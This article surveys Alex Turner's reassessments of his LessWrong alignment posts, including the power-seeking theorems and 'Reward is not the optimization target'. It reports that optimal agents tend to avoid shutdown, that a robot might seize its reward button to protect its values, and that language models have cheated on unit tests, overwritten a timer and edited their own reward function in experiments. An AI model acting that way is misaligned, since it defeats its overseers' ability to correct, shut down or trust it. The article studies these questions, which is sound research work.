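# Alex Turner's reviews of their own alignment posts on LessWrong

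## The annual review and the posts that Turner has reassessed

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Between 2019 and 2022 Turner published widely read posts on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers worked out many of the field's early arguments, and has since publicly reassessed several of them. The best known, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), written with Logan Smith, presents theorems on why AI systems with very different goals might all do best by gaining power. On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note above that post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner also warned there that the post could damage readers' intuitions about alignment, and recommended *Reward is not the optimization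 target* (2022) to anyone with time for only one Turner post.

The power-seeking work came out of Turner's doctorate at Oregon State University, which ran from 2016 to 2022 and dealt with AI systems that avoid large side effects and do not gain power over people. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early version of the accompanying paper, lists the university as Turner's affiliation. Turner now works on the Scalable Alignment team at Google DeepMind, no longer uses LessWrong much, and publishes newer essays on a personal website.

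Turner has reassessed the old posts in review comments, in notes added to the posts, and in separate essays. These are easy to confuse because a single LessWrong page can contain several of them. The power-seeking post now opens with the 2023 note. Turner largely rewrote the text below that note about a year after publication, and an author's note from July 2021 appears in the middle of it. Turner's own review of the post is far down in the comments. Much of the page differs from what Turner and Smith first posted on 5 December 2019.

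### How the annual review works

Each winter, LessWrong holds an annual review of posts from the calendar year before that winter began. The review of posts from 2022, for example, opened on 5 December 2023. The delay is meant to let voters judge whether a post has proved useful once the excitement of its publication has worn off.

LessWrong's annual review has kept roughly the same format from year to year, though the site's team reserves the right to change it. Members first cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and a post needs two votes to advance. They then discuss the posts for four weeks and write reviews as comments. A post needs at least one written review to reach the last phase, two weeks of quadratic voting. Each voter has a fixed budget of points, and the number of points a vote uses rises with roughly the square of its strength, so a vote three times as strong uses about nine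 times as many. Voters can show how strongly they feel about a post, but concentrating on one favourite uses up their points quickly. In the 2022 round, each voter had 500 points and could mark a post as good (+1), important (+4) or extremely important (+9), or vote against it.

Anyone may write a review, but the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* limited voting to accounts created before 1 January 2023. The moderators use the vote and their own judgement to choose the best posts of the year. They printed the early selections as books and now also give the top posts a page on the site.

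Authors may review their own work, sometimes for procedural reasons. One author in the 2022 round explained on LessWrong that nobody else had reviewed the post, which would otherwise have dropped out. Others treat the round as a deadline for repairs, which the prospect of a book gave them good reason to make. In reviews of 2019 LessWrong posts, one author reported adding a missing calculation as a footnote, and another, thirteen months after publication, announced three major changes, the first of them a sharper definition of the post's main term.

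Someone reviewing their own post often knows better than anyone where it went wrong, but they write before the final vote, which their review could influence. Readers can compare a self-review with other people's reviews of the same post, which appear in the same place. In the 2019 round, the alignment researcher John Wentworth also reviewed the power-seeking post. He praised its definition of power but objected to the kind of mathematical model it used. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

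### How the posts fared

The power-seeking post is the seventh of fifteen in Turner's sequence *Reframing Impact* (2019), which is about what makes an event a big deal to someone and how to build AI systems that avoid catastrophic effects. It has the highest karma of the fifteen (karma is LessWrong's running score from ordinary reader votes), with 160 points. The introductory post, also titled *Reframing Impact*, is second with 97. Two readers recommended the introduction for the 2019 review. One nominated the entire sequence for making the notion of "impact" clearer, and the other valued it as an example of how to work through a confused question.

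Turner's posts did less well in the vote than their karma might suggest. According to *2019 Review*, 88 people voted on 116 posts, and the moderators gave extra weight to the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma. None of Turner's posts were in those 61 voters' top fifteen. Habryka, one of the moderators, said that the results overall correlated little with karma, and took this as a sign that the review was adding information.

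Both the power-seeking post and the introduction to the sequence nevertheless went into *The Engines of Cognition*, LessWrong's four-book collection of the best posts of 2019. *Book Launch* lists its contents. The collection has more than fifty essays, and only 116 posts were in the vote, so inclusion showed approval but was not rare. Some of the sequence's later posts, on methods for limiting an AI system's impact, came out in 2020, too late for this round.

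*Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that the number of voters had grown to 238 by the round on 2021 posts. Turner did best in the next round. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, LessWrong members published 5,330 posts in 2022. Of these, 579 received at least one nomination, 363 had the two votes needed for review, and 168 received a review and went to the final vote. "Reward is not the optimization target" came fifth. "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems", in which Turner attacked a standard way of dividing up the alignment problem, came thirteenth. Two more posts Turner wrote or co-wrote, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" and "The shard theory of human values", came 44th and 49th.

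These rankings measure what LessWrong's voters found valuable, which is some evidence about a post's influence and much weaker evidence about its truth. The power-seeking post was nominated, criticized, rewritten and selected for print, and Turner still came to think it had almost no bearing on alignment.

### Reward, policies and instrumental convergence

Turner's change of mind depends on a few terms from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by strengthening behaviour that earns a numerical signal called the reward. Theorists usually describe the system's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and rules for what happens next. These rules depend only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, Turner's first illustration, the state is the game screen.

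A smaller example from the power-seeking post introduces the other terms. From a starting point, an agent can go to candy or to a state named "wait". From "wait" it can go to chocolate or to a hug. Candy, chocolate and the hug are final states, so an agent that reaches one stays there and collects its reward at every later step.

A reward function assigns a number to each state. Suppose it gives candy 0.6, "wait" 0.1, chocolate 0.9 and the hug 0.3. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, so "go to candy" is one policy and "wait, then go to chocolate" is another. To compare them, one adds up the rewards each would collect, counting later rewards for less. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by the discount rate γ (a number between 0 and 1), the third by γ², and so on.

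With γ at 0.5, candy is worth 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 and so on, which comes to 1.2. Waiting for chocolate is worth 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which comes to 1.0, so the agent does better with candy. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 6.0 for candy and 8.2 for chocolate, so the agent does better by waiting. The two totals are equal at γ = 0.625. A policy that collects the highest possible discounted total is an optimal policy for that reward function and discount rate.

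If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1 and γ is very close to 1, the single reward at "wait" hardly matters, and the optimal policy leads to whichever final state has the highest reward. In one third of cases, that is candy. In the other two thirds, it is chocolate or a hug, and the agent has to wait first to reach either. With γ near 0, only the next reward counts, so candy and "wait" are equally likely to be the better choice.

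So a farsighted agent has reason to wait under most reward functions, even though the reward for waiting itself contributes almost nothing. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals find the same means useful. Turner traced the thesis to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Turner's examples were three AI systems that maximize, respectively, paperclips, blue pixels on a webcam and people who look happy. Each could better achieve its goal by resisting shutdown, gaining computing power and preventing anyone from changing that goal.

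All of this concerns optimal policies, and Turner cautioned in the post itself that the policies training produces are rarely optimal. Turner's opinion of the work later changed over the question of how much one can learn about trained policies from a theorem about optimal ones.

### Turner's verdicts in order

Turner published the first correction, "Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence", on 20 December 2019, fifteen days after the original post (LessWrong, 2019). The table below starts with that correction and lists Turner's main verdicts since. It dates review comments by the season of the review round.

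Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method from *Reframing Impact* that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its assigned one. Model-free policy-gradient methods train a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without building a model of the environment to plan with.

| Date | Work judged | Kind of text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2019 | *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* | Separate post | Original claim too general |
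| Winter 2020–21 | The same post | Review comment, with a rewrite | Still excited about it; power-seeking is optimal only under stated conditions |
| 21 July 2021 | The same post | Added note | Newer theorems no longer need independent, identically distributed rewards |
| 2022 | Work on impact measures and power-seeking, including AUP | Later essay, on the doctorate | Proud of the results; AUP no use for aligning advanced AI; should have stopped much earlier |
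| 16 May 2023 | *Seeking Power*, with the same warning planned for related posts | Added note | Technically correct, practically irrelevant, likely to mislead |
| 18 September 2023 | *Reward is not the optimization target* | Added note | Applies to model-free policy-gradient methods |
| Winter 2023–24 | The same post | Review comment | Turner's most important post of 2022, though Turner wishes the key lessons had been written differently |
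| Late 2025 or after | Theorems from the follow-up power-seeking paper | Later essay | Still valid, given assumptions about how an AI chooses its plans |
| Undated | Eleven later posts extending the power-seeking theorems | Note on Turner's website | Wrong to treat reward functions as specifying goals |
| Undated | *Reward is not the optimization target* | Later essay | Defended as a needed correction to arguments common in 2022 |

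The essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* appears on Turner's LessWrong profile. It mentions Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, so it dates from late 2025 or later.

Both review comments are favourable on the whole, while Turner's harshest verdicts came outside the review, in 2022 and 2023. Turner's view of alignment changed in early 2022, largely through conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope, a year after the review of 2019 posts had ended. At least for the power-seeking post, this timing seems to explain the difference better than the possibility that authors go easy on themselves while a vote is pending.

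## The power-seeking theorems and what the 2019 review corrected

The power-seeking theorems bear on a dispute over whether AI systems would pursue power. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the paper that accompanies the post, replied that an agent can seek power without such an instinct. If the layout of its environment makes power useful for most goals, an agent that pursues almost any goal well enough will tend to gain power.

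### Measuring power

Turner used "power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. Money usually increases it, though not for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri, and death removes it. The power a state gives an agent is measured by taking randomly drawn reward functions and averaging how much reward an optimal policy for each would collect from that state. Turner wrote this measure as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word.

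In symbols, let V(s, γ) be that average for state s at discount rate γ, and let m be the average reward of a single state. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × (V(s, γ) − m).

Subtracting m removes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, which it can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so POWER stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can go straight to candy, chocolate or a hug, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 1/2 with one choice, 3/4 with three, and approaches 1 as the number of choices grows.

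When chocolate and the hug are behind the "wait" state again, the agent's POWER at the start depends on γ. With γ near 0 it is 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. With γ near 1 it is 3/4, because all three endings are still within reach. Waiting leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, because two endings remain, while taking the candy leads to a state with a POWER of 1/2. In Turner's definition, an action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. So waiting seeks POWER compared with taking the candy.

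Turner separately measured whether waiting is also the best thing to do, using the probability that an action is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. For waiting, this probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as γ goes from 0 to 1. Turner took this second measure as the formal version of instrumental convergence. One commenter on the post compared POWER to a player's average performance over many tournaments, and the probability of being optimal to the player's number of first places. Turner agreed that this was roughly right. Good averages and first places usually go together, but not always, and the original post had overlooked this.

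The definition compares single actions, so it does not sort whole courses of behaviour into power-seeking and harmless. A clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money first seeks POWER and then gives it up. POWER also depends on the time horizon. If one roommate picks today's ice cream shop and the other picks next year's home, the first has more short-term POWER and the second more long-term POWER. One should not expect an optimal agent to hoard POWER for ever, since people mostly gain money to spend it. Turner therefore looked for theorems about what most agents do when choosing between more POWER and less.

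### Terminal options and shutdown

The main theorem in the rewritten post concerns final states, which Turner called terminal options. Suppose that two actions lead to non-overlapping sets of terminal options, and that one set is strictly larger in Turner's technical sense. If γ is close enough to 1, the action that leads to the larger set seeks more POWER and is more likely to be optimal.

The reasoning is mostly counting, as with the candy. If every final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, how likely an action is to be optimal for a farsighted agent depends on how many final states it can lead to. Turner's example is a position in noughts and crosses, with the usual rules but random rewards for the final boards. Five of the six available moves end the game at once. The sixth can lead to five other final boards, so it is optimal for half of all reward functions, while each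 of the other moves is optimal for a tenth.

The theorem requires a finite environment that the agent can see in full. In the version Turner wrote for the review, rewards must also be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each state's reward is a separate draw from the same distribution. Otherwise, one could rig the example, say by letting only candy ever carry a reward. The post's simplified statement also bans overlap, but the paper's theorems do not. This matters for Pac-Man, where the player reaches the same "game over" screen whether they die now or later.

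Turner then applied the theorem to shutdown, using a small grid world from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent can stay in any of the grid's eleven states, one of which is a trap it can never leave. A farsighted optimal agent enters the trap only if the trap has the highest reward, which happens for one reward function in eleven. If the trap stands for shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown for the other ten in eleven, and adding more states where it can stay raises that proportion. Turner concluded that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state.

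This conclusion depends on representing shutdown as a single state, as *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* acknowledges. The world continues after someone switches a machine off, and a model that distinguished what could happen next could have shutdown lead to many different outcomes. The result also depends on what the agent can do. Turner observed that someone who has to reach a random point on Earth quickly will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they own a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

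A second theorem holds at every discount rate. It applies when the part of the environment an agent can reach through one action contains a copy of everything it can reach through the other, plus something more. Turner thought this result extremely powerful but conceded that few environments may be this symmetrical.

Besides the gap between optimal and trained policies, the rewritten post lists other limits of the theorems, which do not show that power-seeking harms other agents or that designers would find it hard to discourage. An obvious objection is that nobody picks reward functions at random. Turner answered with an analogy: someone with good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually make their computer explode would keep away from the keyboard until they understood the cause, even if they only wanted to type their thesis. This is a fair argument for caution,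 but it doesn't show how often the reward functions that designers write belong to the dangerous majority. Turner's 2023 warning goes much further than these caveats. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the usual fears about AI.

### The claim Turner withdrew

The post was first titled *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*. Two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that the claim of proof rested partly on a theorem Turner had misread.

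The theorem divides a state's POWER into contributions from the different futures that the agent could choose. If one set of futures contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. Turner had thought this made it possible to infer where optimal agents tend to go from where the POWER is. But each future's contribution is already weighted by its probability of being optimal, so calculating the contributions requires knowing the probabilities one hoped to infer. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, the correction of December 2019, Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological". Turner knew of no errors in the proofs.

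The correction includes an example that Shah suggested. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Someone who finishes trade school can still go to college, so trade school gives access to all three careers and has more POWER. But if only careers carry rewards, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best, then two-thirds of the time the best plan is to go straight to college, because trade school would only delay the career.

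After this, Turner could no longer say that agents head for the most powerful states wherever they are. Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving a slightly weaker claim, that from any given starting point, agents tend to move towards states that give them more control over the future. A year later, in the self-review of 23 December 2020, Turner withdrew the unconditional claim that optimal policies tend to seek power, because it was false. Turner remained excited about the post's ideas, formalism and implications, and had spent several hundred hours generalizing the theorems and rewriting the paper.

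The claim fails in a small environment. The agent starts in state 1. If it goes up, it reaches state 2 and stays there. If it goes right, it passes through states 3 and 4, then chooses state 5 or 6 and stays there. Only going right leaves the agent a later choice, so it is the power-seeking action on any reasonable notion of power. But under some distributions of reward, going up is the better choice more often.

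This simplified example uses numbers that are not Turner's. Each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Going up earns the maximum whenever state 2 has a reward of 1, which has a probability of 0.9. Going right earns the maximum only if state 3, state 4 and at least one of states 5 and 6 have a reward of 1, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.802. Going right is less likely to earn the maximum because its value is a weighted average of three rewards, and a single 0 pulls the average down.

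For any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, going up is therefore strictly better with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.802), or about 0.178. Going right is strictly better if state 2 has a reward of 0 and the other path offers any reward, which happens with probability of about 0.100. Otherwise, the two paths tie.

The terminal-options theorem doesn't apply to this case, where the right-hand path has more endings but still does worse when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues assumed that rewards vary continuously, so two states practically never have exactly the same reward. Here rewards can only be 0 or 1, so the best endings often tie, and the rewards along the way then decide which path is better, however little they count.

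Turner's own version uses a continuous distribution in which high rewards are more common than low ones, and a discount rate of 0.12. The post and the paper both put the probability that going up is optimal at about 91%, but the formula in the post gives about 51%. At that discount rate, state 3 alone carries 88% of the weight on the right-hand path, so the comparison is close to a coin toss between two draws from the same distribution. The counterexample still works because 51% is more than half, but the exception is much smaller than Turner reported. For a very farsighted agent, the exception disappears and going right is optimal about two-thirds of the time.

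So the rewritten post replaced "Provably" with "Often" and gave conditions under which the claim holds. One condition was that rewards be independent and identically distributed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the paper, dropped that condition and relied on symmetries in the environment instead. The idea is to take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. If the rewards for the three endings in the candy example are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, there are six ways to assign them. Candy gets the 0.9 in two of them, and in the other four a farsighted agent should wait. The same count works for any three different rewards, so it needs no assumption about the distribution they came from.

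It does treat all the shuffled versions as equally important. Turner and colleagues recognized that designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others, since they usually try to specify a good one. A 2022 follow-up paper on what Turner called retargetable decision-makers did not rely on optimal policies.

### "Robustly instrumental"

The 2020 rewrite also changed the post's vocabulary. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the paper, had asked Turner about instrumental convergence, "what, exactly, is doing the converging?" Convergence normally means that something approaches a limit, but nothing does here, because an action either is or isn't optimal for many reward functions.

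Turner accepted the criticism. "Instrumentally robust" seemed ambiguous, because it could suggest an agent being robust for instrumental reasons. Turner settled on "robustly instrumental" and used the phrase in the post's title and the paper's introduction. Turner argued that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of the thesis concerns means that serve a wide range of goals and doesn't involve a limiting process either. Turner knew that people were used to the old term, which already had a Wikipedia page, but thought that if the term was ever going to change, this was the time to do it.

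The new name did not catch on. By 2022 Turner had given it up, and the post went back to the older language with a small adjustment. Turner still prefers "convergently instrumental" to "instrumentally convergent", because the action's usefulness converges across goals and the agent does not. None of this affected the theorems. Zador's argument in the earlier debate shows that the underlying definition was natural enough. Zador had argued that killing all humans would be an optimal strategy in almost no scenarios, which is a claim about the same kind of probability but reaches the opposite conclusion.

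### What the model leaves out

In the 2019 review, John Wentworth accepted that Turner had proved instrumental convergence likely under a wide range of conditions, but objected that the proofs don't show which features of the world produce it.

Wentworth blamed the use of MDPs without internal structure. In such a model, each state stands for the entire world, and any action that changes anything moves the whole world to a new state. A state contains no separate objects, so it is hard to describe resources, two agents competing for them, or an agent that cares about only one part of the world. Wentworth preferred a network of variables, some of them under an agent's control, that shows what influences what.

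Wentworth illustrated the alternative with real-time strategy games. In the long run, the position of any one unit hardly matters, but each player's stock of resources does, because it determines what that player can build later. He suspected that, more generally, only a few of the many things an agent can affect nearby have much influence far away, so agents with quite different long-range goals will compete to control the same few things. This would explain convergence by a fact about the world that can be stated without mentioning agents. Wentworth expected such an account to agree with Turner's and hoped the two would complement each other.

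Turner agreed, and compared the power-seeking theorems to the Sylow theorems from group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. The Sylow theorems place strong limits on a finite group's internal structure once a mathematician knows how many elements it has. Turner imagined having these theorems but no easy way to find the size of any group. Similarly, the power-seeking theorems allow firm conclusions about anyone's MDP once a few summary facts about its layout are known, but nobody has the MDP of the real world. Turner still saw value in a definition of power that does not depend on how one divides the world into parts, and Wentworth called the Sylow analogy perfect.

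In the rewritten post, Turner responded to this ignorance by arguing that any reasonable model of a real task would show convergence, rather than by proposing to find the one correct model. For example, if a model represents deactivation as one state, most agents in it will not agree to be deactivated. This may well be right, but the argument then depends heavily on a judgement about which models are reasonable, and that judgement cannot come from the theorems. Wentworth's account would help people know what to look for in the world before they choose a model.

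### The same theorems as good news

Another reader liked the post and the paper but worried about how much depended on presentation. Turner had roughly presented the results as showing that seeking power is bad, that keeping options open is a way of seeking power, and that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. The reader proposed saying instead that irreversible changes are bad, and that optimal agents should be expected to avoid them because they tend to keep their options open. The reader suspected that the second framing would have left many people reassured about AI systems instead of feeling that the mathematics had confirmed their fears.

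Turner replied with the example of a branching tree in which only the endpoints have value. At each fork, most goals favour the branch with more endpoints, so agents tend to preserve their options until they are ready to use them up, and every agent finishes at a single endpoint with no options left. Turner also agreed that people should not change their minds too much because of the post, but for a different reason, its focus on optimal policies.

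The reader pointed out that the tree forces the agent to make irreversible decisions, and asked about a tree in which the agent could go back along exactly one branch. The reader thought that branch would probably be the most popular choice, though not necessarily the choice of a majority.

Parts of the paper support each reading. In the later version, Turner and colleagues considered a robot in a room with a vase and concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because a broken vase means fewer options. They also concluded that agents which maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown, for much the same reason. In both cases the agent protects its own options. Whether people should welcome this depends on whether it reduces their options, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why that tends to happen.

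## "Reward is not the optimization target": what Turner kept and what Turner withdrew

The power-seeking theorems describe policies that maximize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that training with reward usually doesn't produce such policies, which removes one reason to treat the theorems as forecasts. Turner had believed the opposite throughout a doctorate on RL theory. The essay argues that a trained agent will probably not come to value its reward signal above everything else. It also argues that designers should think of a reward function as a schedule for strengthening behaviour, because it does not state which outcomes are good.

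### How reward changes a network

The argument starts from the arithmetic of training. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of lecture notes, gives the simplest rule of this kind, called REINFORCE:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ × Rₜ₊₁ × ∇ ln π(Aₜ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and t counts the updates. A is the action the policy took, and π(A) is the probability the policy gave it. The term ∇ ln π(A) is the direction to nudge the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α is a step size. The reward multiplies the nudge, so a large reward makes the action much more likely, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

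Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by comparing their scores, which start out equal, and the step size is 0.05. It takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The rule adds 0.025 to that action's score and subtracts 0.025 from the other's, so the probability of the first action rises from 50% to about 51.2%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 52.5%. The policy doesn't need to represent, predict or want reward for this step to work.

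Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of past rewards. Van Roy gives the example of two actions that yield a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94. Without a baseline, training strengthens almost every choice, good or bad, so the policy fluctuates and may never settle on the better action. With one, an action becomes more likely only if it does better than average. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner described reward as controlling the learning rate on each piece of experience, and acknowledged in a footnote having left out this distinction for a less technical audience.

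The same rule can train a language model. The text so far is the state, the next token (a word or part of one) is the action, and the reward may come only at the end, if the model answers a maths problem correctly.

Turner originally wrote that reward in policy-gradient methods reinforces the computations that came before it. This is not true in general, and on 15 November 2022 Turner corrected the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction fits the rule above, because the gradient points towards whatever change makes the action more likely, whether or not that change strengthens a computation the network has just run.

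### The pizza and the button

Turner's main example is someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite: it will be fun to see my friends, the pizza shop is nearby, this slice is mine and I'm hungry. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but not to seek reward for its own sake.

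But if someone went there thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, their brain would strengthen that thought as well, and in time they might become what Turner called a reward optimizer. Such an agent gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In this example, it would rather get the reward without the pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward.

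Turner complicated the example in a footnote, guessing that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If pleasure and reward were the same thing in the brain, that would mean most people fail the essay's test, at least for pizza. Turner thought pleasure and reward were probably different but did not know how they relate.

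Turner then imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may eventually understand what the button does. But its training has strengthened habits of finding rubbish and binning it, and if it pressed the button itself, it would only learn to press the button more. A robot that cares about binning rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope remarked that it might still want control of the button to stop anyone changing its values in ways it would not endorse, which would be power-seeking but not reward-seeking.

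Turner considered the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, and replied that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors an agent that wants red objects as much as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care about genetic fitness above all.

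Theorems also show that some RL algorithms converge on an optimal policy. Turner pointed out that if these theorems applied to real learners, an agent would have to cross the world to take a drug it had never tried, provided the reward was large enough. A real agent that tried every action once, as such theorems may require, would soon die.

These replies show that training need not produce a reward optimizer, but they don't show that it probably won't. For that, Turner relied partly on a reply to another objection, that an agent early in training might think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it", and training might then strengthen that thought. Turner asked why the agent wouldn't think the same about the blue wall of the room it works in. Neither thought seemed to Turner to deserve special attention.

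Turner conceded in the essay that capable agents would probably have weaker, secondary values around reward and that the choice of algorithm might matter. Turner had also not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. In September 2023 Turner added the note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Those methods are still used in much of language model training, so RL on pretrained models, which Turner had not analysed, became the most important case.

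### The self-review and the dispute with Bengio

In a self-review, Turner ranked the essay first among their own posts of 2022 and hoped readers would apply its lesson well beyond RL, for example to supervised fine-tuning. Turner also regretted using too many in-group terms and conventions, which had limited the essay's reach.

Turner had been working on "shards", motivations that become active in particular situations, and had thought that alignment researchers should predict which shards training would form and make sure none were directed at bad things, such as reward. Turner was now less attached to this plan. Turner expected the most important AI systems to be language models with tools and scaffolding (ordinary software that runs the model and connects it to other programs), and expected the models themselves to be tools without goals of their own.

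Another reviewer, Olli Järviniemi, ranked the post among the best of the year, later retracted the review, and then restored it. Järviniemi attributed the retraction to insecurity about the details of RL algorithms and to conforming with people who disagreed with Turner. The restored review clarified that Järviniemi thought various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and counted a Claude model's cheating on unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) as a real example. A casual reader would think the essay had ruled out such behaviour.

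Turner's self-review also argued that leading researchers still made the old mistake. At an alignment workshop, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio had shown a slide that Turner interpreted as meaning that RL trains agents to maximize reward. Turner objected during questions, and Bengio was incredulous. They talked afterwards and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio still disagreed. This worried Turner because Bengio has some influence on AI policy, and policymakers might come to distrust RL methods merely because researchers had chosen words like "reward" and "agent".

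A commenter suspected that the two had misunderstood each other. Bengio might have meant that the training process searches for a policy that maximizes reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy seeks reward. The first claim is textbook mathematics. Van Roy shows that the average REINFORCE update points in the direction that increases the policy's average reward fastest. Training therefore moves the policy towards higher reward, though it may stop well short of the maximum, and a policy may score well in training for any number of reasons.

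Turner was fairly sure this was not the explanation. According to Turner, Bengio was talking about how trained policies behave in situations unlike their training, and his next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced agents will interfere with the source of their reward. Bengio later seemed to back away from that position, which Turner found hard to reconcile with the slides. We have only Turner's side of the conversation, so it's hard to know what Bengio meant. The commenter's distinction is still useful, and it's easy to miss because the essay's title mentions only one optimization target.

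### Reward hacking and the withdrawn argument

By 2025, language models were cheating on tests often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. Turner replied in an essay that is undated on Turner's own site but listed on LessWrong under 19 December 2025. Turner had earlier drafted a post admitting that some of the 2022 essay's predictions were wrong, but then decided that the 2022 essay had never been about this kind of cheating.

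The reply depends on a distinction between two things that researchers have called "reward hacking" since 2016. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the highest possible value. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for example by hardcoding the answers to a unit test. Turner judged that nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

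Reward tampering is not always easy to distinguish from specification gaming. One commenter mentioned a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. Another commenter thought this was not reward tampering, because the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might. On that view, a system can corrupt almost everything its reward depends on and still count as gaming the specification. A third saw little practical difference between the two kinds of system, except in the rare case where one gets the chance to overwrite the reward number itself.

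Turner now divided the 2022 essay into three claims: reward is not the optimization target by definition; reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals; and systems trained with RL will not primarily optimize their reward signal. Turner stood by the first two and thought the evidence so far supported the third.

Most of that evidence came from Anthropic's paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, and then gave it an opportunity to edit its own reward function. Turner wrote that the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 of 32,768. Tampering was still very rare, as Turner had said. However, a model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials, so practice at lesser forms of cheating did make tampering more likely.

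Turner acknowledged that the experiment tested only tampering. A model might also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and nobody had a reliable way to test for this. The model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that it wants to do well. It may also be imitating what it has read about AI systems, want reward as a means to something else, or value reward itself.

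Turner withdrew one argument from 2022, which held that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the system would not yet know what reward was. People, similarly, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward before RL begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start, and training can strengthen them. Turner had been picturing robots that learn from scratch and had not understood language models well enough to see this. The reply about the blue wall fails for the same reason, since a language model has read a great deal about AI systems that seek reward and presumably very little about ones that seek blue walls.

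This was one of three reasons Turner now thought reward optimizers more likely than in 2022. Second, a model might pick up the stereotype that clever AI systems always pursue reward, recognize itself as a clever AI system, and act accordingly. Third, Turner had come to think that language models were much easier to steer than they had seemed, so it would be easier to steer one towards reward, perhaps just by telling it to prioritize reward.

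Turner still predicted that RL would not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and wrote two forecasting questions that could prove this wrong. The first resolves "yes" if a credible published result shows a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- It learned this from standard RL, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
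- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second question also requires that the behaviour come from RL itself and not from stories about misaligned AI. Researchers could show this by reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI, removing the stereotype from the model, or providing a credible analysis. Because a "yes" to this question requires a "yes" to the first, it cannot be more probable than a "yes" to the first.

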